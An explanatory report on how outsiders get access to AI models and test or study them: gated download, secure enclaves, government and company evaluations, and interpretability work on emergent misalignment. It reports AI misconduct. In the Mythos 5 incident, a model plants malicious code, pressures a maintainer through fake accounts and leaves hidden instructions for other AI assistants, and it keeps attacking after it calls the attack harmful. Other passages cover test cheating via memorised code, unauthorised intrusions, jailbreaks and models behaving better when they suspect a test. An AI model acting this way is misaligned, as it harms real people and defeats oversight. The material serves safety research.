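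Reducing the hardware and engineering that researchers need still matters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, although far better open-weight models were available. Publishing the better models' weights had not been enough to get most researchers to study them, and the team suspects that hardware and engineering were part of the reason.

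Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to offer closed models in the same way. Anthropic has had a similar system for its own staff, called Garçon, which lets them inspect large models on a remote cluster. Because Garçon lets researchers run any code, they cannot safely share a copy of the model, and each needs a separate one. That is expensive even for employees, and a developer would be unlikely to let strangers run arbitrary code next to its weights. NNsight avoids the problem by sending a graph of defined operations instead of arbitrary code.

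### What a deep interface can give away

An interface can reveal facts about a model's design even if the weight file never leaves the developer's servers. Log-probabilities are an example. In its last step, a typical language model turns a list of *d* internal numbers into a score for each of the *V* tokens it knows:

*scores = W × h*

Here *h* is the list of internal numbers and *W* is a table of weights with *V* rows and *d* columns. If *V* is 100,000 and *d* is 8,000, every list of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 8,000 columns. Someone who collects the full scores for 10,000 prompts will find that at most 8,000 of the lists are independent and can calculate the others from those. This reveals *d*, which indicates how large the model is. Log-probabilities are the same scores minus a constant for each prompt, so they reveal nearly as much.

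Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could learn a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen knew of research that had identified a model's top layer this way, but none that had identified the layers below. A developer can make this harder by returning log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but that also hinders researchers who want to measure rare answers.

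Charnock and colleagues cite work suggesting that people with access to a model's activations and gradients might recover parts of the model or even its weights. They think developers can reduce this risk by providing access through an API that keeps the weights on their own servers, and by using logs, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

NDIF's servers can compute the one number an experiment needs, such as the change in a token's score, and return that instead of thousands of activations. NDIF does this to avoid sending large amounts of data, but a developer could require it to limit leaks. This restriction would hinder exploratory research most, because a researcher who does not yet know what to look for needs to see the raw activations.

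### Submitted code and secure enclaves

A developer that will not show a model's internals can still run an outsider's analysis of them. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a version of this from OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. An auditor writes and debugs the analysis code using a mock model and mock data. The developer then runs the finished code on the real model, and the auditor downloads the results. The code can read anything the developer permits. But the auditor has to trust the developer to run it unaltered on the right model, and the developer learns exactly what the auditor is testing.

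A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. It is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. The developer and the researcher first agree on a program. The chip loads it and issues a signed statement of which program is running. The developer then sends in the weights and the researcher sends in the tests, both encrypted. Only the agreed results come out, so neither sees what the other sent.

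A zero-knowledge proof has a narrower use. The developer runs a test and publishes a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the result. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

In principle, an enclave could support white-box analysis of a closed model. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that such privacy tools probably had to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still required all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave also protects the weights only if the results the parties have agreed to release do not reveal them. The developer therefore has to approve every program in advance, and a researcher who wants to change an experiment halfway through has to ask again.

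### Gated download

With gated download, a researcher applies for the weights, the developer checks who the researcher is and what the work is for, and the two sign an agreement. The researcher then runs the model on their own hardware, with full white-box access, and doesn't need permission for each experiment. *Beyond the Binary* suggests allowing only credentialed researchers to download models that exceed safety thresholds but offer clear scientific benefit.

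The developer gives up nearly all control in exchange. Shevlane argues that recipients can easily pass information on, so a developer who chooses the first recipients does not control who ends up with it. In early 2023, Meta sent the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later a copy was circulating online.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights within a year. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks them is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for 20 recipients and 87% for 200. A developer that takes leaks seriously will therefore share the weights with only a few recipients, which will exclude most of the people who would have used a public release.

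Some people on the list will lack the hardware to run the model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the hardware that researchers reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading conference. Groups with industry ties reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did. The data are old, but the problem largely remains, because the weights of the largest open-weight model take up the memory of at least 38 accelerators.

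Shevlane also considered distributing locked copies of a model. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or adjust the model so that any change to its weights ruins its performance. Unlike a model behind an ordinary API, a locked copy could run offline, for instance in a self-driving car that cannot count on a connection. But Shevlane calls controlling software on someone else's computer an "uphill struggle". The user has unlimited time to try to break the lock, and the developer cannot monitor the attempts.

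### On-site access

A researcher can also visit the developer and use its machines through a terminal in a secure room. The access can be as deep as the two sides agree, and can include internal documents that an API would not provide. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries: screening visitors, escorting them, giving them accounts that switch off automatically, and forbidding wireless connections on outside devices. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes "clean teams", people who may see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

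On-site access protects the weights far better than gated download, but it can serve only a few people. Each visit needs support from the developer's staff, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack people with the experience or time to provide it. Visitors also cannot easily rerun an experiment after they leave, such as when a reviewer asks for another check. These limits matter less for an audit with a fixed end than for research that changes direction.

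### What academics could apply for in September 2026

Most academics apply to a public access programme rather than negotiate a visit or an enclave. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) screened 15 of these programmes on 19 September 2026 and included ten. Of the other five, three had passed their deadlines and two offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI.

AI developers ran six of the ten programmes, and universities, a consortium and a public agency ran the rest. Six programmes gave credits, two gave subscription seats, one allocated computing power and one offered a mixture. Credits and seats pay for more use of existing services, but do not help someone who needs to examine a model's internal workings.

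Lavinda expected to find many hidden conditions that a researcher's institution would have to meet, but found only three across all ten programmes. Nine of the ten also stated who could apply. The public terms were much less clear about what happened after an award:

| What the public terms did not establish | First coding pass | Second coding pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
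| Any measure of use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Who is liable for how people use the access | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A clear path from award to intended use, without further action by the institution | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Lavinda used AI models to help code the documents in two separate passes. The passes agreed on duration for all ten programmes, but they agreed on the path from award to use for only five. Cohen's kappa for the path was 0.275, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The last row of the table also combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones. The sample covers ten programmes, mostly American, as they stood on one day.

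Lavinda also followed a single award, a 25-seat workspace for a research team she led at an American university. The university told staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. She received an automatic ticket but no substantive reply within eighteen days, and the university had still not answered when the study came out. The case shows that an award can stall this way but not how often, and Lavinda had a stake in the process she was reporting on.

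The case is also weak evidence for open weights. The university's rule covered free products, so a request to run a downloaded model might have ended up in the same queue. Lavinda proposes that programmes report how many awards lead to use, how long that takes, and whether the work is still going after a fixed period such as 90 days.

### Who decides who gets in

Any arrangement that gives deeper access than an ordinary API needs someone to choose its users, usually the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen found that many programmes asked applicants for a research plan, and that OpenAI and Cohere listed the topics that interested them most. This helps to screen out bad applications, but it also lets a company favour research that suits its priorities or does not threaten its business. A review of seven companies, supported by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), described some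 researcher access programmes as unresponsive.

Kembery and Reed call companies' access decisions ad hoc and opaque. They want each company to publish a grid showing groups of users, such as governments, auditors, researchers and the public, and kinds of access, from a chat window to a download. Each company would also commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking each kind of access. Different groups may well need different rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that AI companies have treated governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders differently.

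A company can let researchers in and still keep a good deal of control. In one case, outside academics worked with Meta's staff to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who had spent more than 500 hours observing the project. Wagner found the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

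The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say on study design and interpretation. But Meta paid for the study, could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let the academics invent new features to test. It also kept the raw data on individual users.

One team asked Meta for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another team was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

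The academics who studied social media with Meta had a lot of freedom, but within limits that Meta set and that they could not fully see. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) nonetheless describes them as having had full operational and intellectual independence. Researchers who study a closed AI model through its developer's interface face much the same limits. They may be free to run any experiment the interface allows and still not know what else the developer could have made available.

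Harrington and Vermeulen therefore propose an independent body to mediate access. It would vet researchers, distribute subsidised API access, and authorise deeper access to models, data and documents. A public research programme, a government AI institute or an industry-funded organisation could do this. Shevlane similarly proposed a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may do what with each. It would also help university labs and small companies that cannot afford to build their own secure service.

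How much such a body could change depends on whether a developer can overrule it. Harrington and Vermeulen compare a 2022 proposal for a review board with the European Union's Digital Services Act. Under the proposal, researchers would submit their goals, the access they need and an ethics statement. The board would recommend projects, but the developer would make the final decision. The Act lets vetted researchers request data from large online platforms. Companies may refuse only if they do not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger the security of their service or the protection of confidential information. Harrington and Vermeulen think access to AI models may need a similar law, since developers had been reluctant to give even Britain's AI Safety Institute access before release.

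A legal right of access could stop a developer from cutting off an approved project, but the researchers still wouldn't have their own copy of the model and would depend on the developer's machines and staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines this kind of dependence in twelve African projects, including who controlled the computing power and model access in each and whether a provider could withdraw them.

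An AI law that copied the exception for confidential information would also let developers cite confidentiality against almost any request for deep access, because log-probabilities, activations and gradients can all reveal how a company built its model. The law would have to specify how much of a model's design developers must be prepared to expose to approved researchers, or require developers to run the researchers' experiments in a form that exposes less.

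## Testing by outsiders

An outside test starts with a question about a model, such as whether it can break into computer networks. The tester needs access to the model and time to test it. The results then have to reach the public, and somebody has to act on them. Releasing the weights affects some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | Open-weight model | Closed model, uninvited tester | Closed model, invited tester |
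| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may test | Anyone who can run the model or pay a host | Anyone with an account | People the developer accepts |
| What they receive | The weights, without the developer's separate filters | Text from the product, filters included | Whatever they negotiate, sometimes with the filters off |
| When they can test | After release, for as long as they like | After release, until the developer closes the account or retires the model | Sometimes before release, often for only a few days |
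| What they may publish | Whatever they find | Whatever they find, within the terms of service | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Whether the developer must respond | Not normally | Not normally | Only under a contract or law that requires it |

### Testing without permission

In the summer of 2026, CAISI, an American government body, tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without needing anything from the company. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, so they sent no requests to Z.ai or to any company that hosts its models. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, they had to use APIs.

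Results from PortBench, a private CAISI test, cast doubt on one of Z.ai's claims, that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 came closer to Opus 4.8 on a well-known public coding test, scoring 75.3% against 87.1%.

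CAISI also tested areas in which Z.ai had published no results. In cybersecurity, it used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, it refused none of them. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an AI agent through text planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2.

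An API would have been enough for nearly all of this, because CAISI mostly sent prompts and scored the answers. But because CAISI had its own copy, Z.ai could not turn the testers away, see their private questions or give them a different version from the published one. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on safeguards.

Testers who run their own copy also have to set it up properly. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. It found that scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so a less careful tester could easily have underrated the model.

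Other governments can do the same. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models lagged closed ones in cybersecurity by 6–10 months for most of 2025, and that the gap had narrowed since. The institute also worked with CAISI on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came out a week after Moonshot AI launched the model. In that week, the two institutes had time for only a small set of tests.

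### Four evaluations of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. By the end of October, at least four outside organisations had published evaluations of its cybersecurity abilities, including Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but accepted that it can also help defenders.

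Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, because it had restricted access to its own most capable cybersecurity model. The comparison may also favour Claude, since a company has probably hardened its own models against the attacks its staff know about. But anyone who doubts the figures for GLM-5.3 can download the model and try to reproduce them. They can check the claim about Claude only if they have accounts with Anthropic and the company tolerates their repeated attacks.

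The other evaluations support at least part of Anthropic's account. CAISI's assessment, published twelve days earlier, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, as Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

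*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the security company Irregular's tests of the weights that Z.ai had published. Irregular gave the model 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring a series of dependent steps through a simulated network. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

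Irregular also found a reason to distrust high scores, which it would have missed had it only counted correct answers. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model was helped by reproducing the original code from memory, which could reveal what had changed. The model repeatedly output memorised code even after Irregular told it not to.

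It is less clear how much these findings depended on open weights. A prompt can get past a model's refusals through an API, so a result like Anthropic's does not in principle require downloading the weights. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code. Open weights made more difference to who could run these tests than to what they could find.

### Testing a model by changing it

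Open weights also let testers modify a model and see how it behaves. They can, for example, fine-tune away its refusals or alter its activations while it writes. Charnock and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2025), who found that such methods test a model more rigorously than prompts alone. These methods can uncover dangerous abilities that prompts miss, so they give a better idea of the worst the model could do.

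CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2 but tested the model with its trained refusals in place, and described its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Even well-equipped testers may use downloaded weights much as they would use an API, because modifying a large model takes extra work or because their question does not require it.

How much these tests matter also depends on who can change the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a test that leaves its refusals intact understates the danger. If a developer lets nobody fine-tune a closed model, prompt-based attacks better reflect what its customers can do. Some of the extra testing that open weights make possible is therefore needed only because the weights are open.

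Tests that modify the model are useful even for closed models, because someone might steal the weights and the model might hide an ability during tests. A developer can let outsiders run many of these tests through a fine-tuning interface that accepts harmful examples. Until January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluators who had tried full white-box testing on a closed model. Most of the evidence that such tests work comes from open-weight models.

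### Testing before release

Outsiders who rely on published weights can test a model only after the developer has decided to publish them, which is the most important decision about the model and cannot be reversed. To test the model before release, outsiders need an invitation from the developer, whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

Z.ai issued such invitations for GLM-5.3. It announced the model but withheld the weights for two weeks to complete safety evaluations and strengthen security, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. CAISI's and Anthropic's reports came out after the weights were public, so neither could have affected the decision to release them.

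Developers of closed models also often invite outsiders to test them before release, but give the testers little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Britain's AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that went wrong. Giving them longer can delay the launch, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version.

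Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they will meet their obligations under EU law. Under the code, they should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. For most evaluations, at least 20 business days counts as appropriate, about four times what the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. The code does not specify what kind of access to the model is appropriate, except that this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods.

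Charnock and colleagues tried to make those phrases concrete by defining three access levels. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level and phrase in the Code | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, best practice | Text from the model, its checkpoints and a version without refusals; full reasoning; filters on or off | Topics covered in training, the model's standing instructions, a list of safety measures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
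| 2, state of the art | Fine-tuning on any data, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| 3, more innovative | Activations, gradients, custom training methods, direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

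They think that leading developers could already offer the second level without serious security risks. They acknowledge that they are interpreting the Code when they match its phrases to levels, and companies could read it differently. A developer that wants to offer less can argue that a few days of ordinary prompting was appropriate for its model.

An open-weight release gives every tester most of the model access in the third level, but it may come with none of the information. Access and information cannot replace each other. Testers cannot reliably find a hidden trigger in the model from even a full description of the training data, or learn from the weights which tests the developer ran and chose not to publish.

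### Testing filters, monitoring and internal use

A company offers a closed model to the public as part of a larger system that includes filters and monitoring for misuse. The company's staff may use the model with fewer restrictions than customers face. None of this is in the weights, so outsiders would learn little about how well a developer runs its service from even a perfect test of a downloaded model.

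Invited testers can examine some of these things. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters to attack, along with details of how the filters work, their known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign to particular texts. Testers who see the scores can find out how close a failed attack came to getting past a filter, which an ordinary customer can't.

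Only the developer has records of what its models have done internally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

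Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The review found no other incident as serious. The fourth case came to light partly because Anthropic was preparing material for an outside reviewer. Testing with the weights could not have uncovered it, because the evidence was in the company's files. METR also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and reported gaps in October 2026.

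### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

The most detailed recent example of what invited testers can do with a closed model began with an accident in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AISI. Several models, with internet access and some filters off, had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

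In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project unrelated to the challenge. It created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. It had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

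*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident to test whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook a real person for a simulated one. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.

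From each edited summary, they did two things:

1. They let the model continue the task. Another AI model made up the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.
2. They asked the model directly about the maintainer, including whether an attack would harm a real person.

The experiment had nine versions, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 additions, each run 25 times per model. With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it kept attacking. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in every run. With only 25 runs of that version, the true rate could be as low as about 89%, but the gap between what the model said and did is far too large to be chance.

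The team then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. The team listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 reasoned this way more than the other models tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability does not explain it.

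To see whether the incident was a fluke, the team tested eight models on 100 other simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
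| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models do not prove that they are safer. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models suspected one much more often and may have behaved better as a result. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model correctly concluded in 89% of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for text before the test ended, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

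The study needed more access than an ordinary customer has, with the cybersecurity filters off and the models' full reasoning visible to the team. But the methods were prompts, summaries and written answers. The team had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they call their evidence indirect. They also could not verify that the model's written reasoning reflected how it reached its decisions.

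If Mythos 5 had been open-weight, other groups could have repeated the simulated experiments and looked in its activations for signs that it treated the maintainer as real. They still would not have known how it was trained or had the original transcripts, which contained sensitive information about real people.

### Publishing the results and getting a response

A tester who depends on a developer for access may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the developer. The Mythos 5 study shows that this dependence need not prevent a critical report. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts and a larger group could read redacted versions. Both published their analyses on the same day, and AISI shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review. But AISI is a government institute and had run the original test itself, so it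 had much more bargaining power than a small university group would.

Testers of open-weight models do not need to negotiate any of this. CAISI could publish its criticisms of GLM-5.2 without worrying that Z.ai would withhold the next model, since Z.ai would probably post that one on Hugging Face too.

Getting the developer to act is harder in both cases. CAISI reported in July that GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack. GLM-5.3 also refused none of the 13 scenarios that Irregular tested that autumn. The tests were different, so they do not show that Z.ai ignored the earlier finding, but there is little sign that the finding changed the model's behaviour. The developer of a closed model can respond to a new attack by updating its filters for every customer at once, which an open-weight developer cannot do.

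A finding can matter even if the developer does nothing, because regulators or customers can respond to it. A bank might avoid a model that breaks its instructions, or a government might decide not to buy it. This can happen with both open and closed models, provided the results are public and people trust whoever produced them.

### Audits, bounties and legal protection

Seger and colleagues judged that, for highly capable models, other arrangements could provide much of the external evaluation that open release makes possible. The Mythos 5 study supports this as far as depth of testing goes, since a few well-placed testers learned a great deal about a closed model. It is harder to replace the large number of people who can test an open-weight model without asking permission, and doing so would probably take several arrangements at once.

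Developers choose their own auditors, so they can avoid people who have criticised them, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Audits would be more independent if a regulator, or the kind of independent body that Harrington and Vermeulen proposed for research access, assigned auditors from a list of qualified groups. Developers could pay into a common fund, and auditors could publish without the developer's approval except where details would help attackers. The AEF-1 standard, described by Charnock and colleagues, already sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever is being tested. With a secure enclave or an on-site visit, an assigned auditor could in principle run any test that someone holding the weights could run.

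Even good auditors test only what somebody commissions them to test. An official auditor may test whether a model can help build a weapon but never check how it responds to speakers of a minority language. People who know about such problems need a way to investigate them on their own initiative.

Developers can offer bounties, which pay anyone who reports harmful behaviour by a model. An early trial by OpenAI drew more than 1,500 submissions but produced few new findings. Reading that many at 15 minutes each would take one person about ten working weeks. Bounties are also better at finding single failures than at measuring how common they are, because a participant is paid for one shocking answer but may not be paid for carefully showing that a failure occurs in 2% of conversations. The developer sets the rules, and can exclude subjects it doesn't want reports on.

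Legal protection would help outsiders study closed models. Testing safeguards often means trying to get past them, which terms of service commonly forbid. A researcher who does this may look just like an attacker to the company, which may close the account mid-study or threaten to sue. Under a "safe harbour", the company promises not to punish testers who follow certain rules, such as reporting serious flaws privately first and leaving other people's data alone. A law could require every developer to offer the same protection.

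For tests that only need prompts and answers, an API with this protection comes close to what open weights offer. Testers would still need a way to appeal to someone outside the company if it accused them of bad faith. If they had to register and get approval first, the company would again be choosing who tests its models. The protection also would not give testers deeper access, such as the ability to fine-tune the model.

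Rivals and foreign governments are the hardest testers to accommodate this way. Few companies would switch off their cybersecurity filters for a competitor, and an American developer would be unlikely to do so for a Chinese state institute, or a Chinese developer for CAISI. Yet these testers have strong reasons to look for faults and the money to do it well. An institute that both sides trusted could test closed models for them, but it would need the consent of the developers and probably of their governments. CAISI and Anthropic tested Z.ai's models without needing that consent.

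## Safety research and the study of model internals

Outsiders can do much of their testing with prompts alone, but interpretability and alignment researchers also need to fine-tune models, study their activations and sometimes work with the weights directly. They therefore have a stronger case for needing open weights than most testers do.

### How researchers take a model apart

An interpretability researcher typically records a model's activations on many texts, looks for a pattern that goes with some concept, and then changes the pattern to see whether the model behaves differently. A single number among the activations seldom means anything by itself. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that learns to break activations down into simpler parts. It learns a long list of fixed directions, *d₁*, *d₂* and so on, and rewrites the activations *x* at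 each token as a sum of them:

*x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

Here *b* is a constant and each *f* is the strength of one direction. Training rewards sums that are close to *x* but allows only a few strengths to differ from zero at each token. With this limit, many directions match things a person can recognise, such as sarcasm or legal language. Researchers call these directions features and work out what each one represents by reading the passages where it is strongest.

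A feature can be strong whenever a model lies without helping to cause the lie. To find out, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

*x′ = x + αd*

If a positive *α* makes an honest model lie and a negative *α* stops a dishonest one from lying, the feature probably helps cause the lying.

Training an autoencoder on a model's activations takes a great deal of data. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, collected three billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. If each one was a list of 7,000 two-byte numbers, they would fill about 42 terabytes. Few developers would send that much through an API, so anyone who trains an autoencoder has to process the activations where the model runs, either on their own machines or on a platform that runs experiments remotely.

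To study a flaw, alignment researchers often create it in a model on purpose. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Making one requires fine-tuning, and understanding it usually requires comparing the model's internals before and after.

### The discovery of emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned harming people. Yet the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Some answers expressed a willingness to kill humans or a wish to take over the world. Copies trained on secure code did not give such answers. Betley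 and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, because narrow training had made the model behave badly in general.

The size of the effect depended heavily on which questions were asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they drew interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the figure was 6%.

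This discovery required only a fine-tuning interface and the ability to sample answers. The team also ran the experiment on open-weight models, but the striking result came from a closed one, and OpenAI's interface did not let them see what had changed inside it.

Researchers who wanted to look inside turned to small open-weight models. Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Turner's team also made the change to the model as small as they could. Instead of retraining a whole table of weights *W*, they added the product of two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*:

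*W′ = W + uvᵀ*

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers, while *u* and *v* together hold 10,000. A change to one such table was enough to cause emergent misalignment, so researchers had far less to search through.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) then took a similar model and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an ordinary model's activations made it misaligned. Removing it made many misaligned models behave better, even though they had been trained on different data. Neither experiment would have been possible through OpenAI's interface, which did not let customers read activations or choose which weights to train.

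### What OpenAI learned from its own models

Wang and colleagues had full access to GPT-4o. They first tested whether other kinds of bad training data had the same effect as insecure code. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from law to car maintenance, and to give each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

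To find the cause, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, using part of the text from which GPT-4o had originally learned. Their search then had four steps:

1. They measured how strong each feature was, on average, while the original and fine-tuned models answered a set of 44 test questions.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had grown most.
3. They steered the original model towards each of these to see which made it misaligned, and the fine-tuned models away from them to see which made those behave better.
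4. They read the passages in which the most effective features were strongest.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful, which the team named the "toxic persona", was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters. Its growth perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, and these characters tend to behave badly in other ways too.

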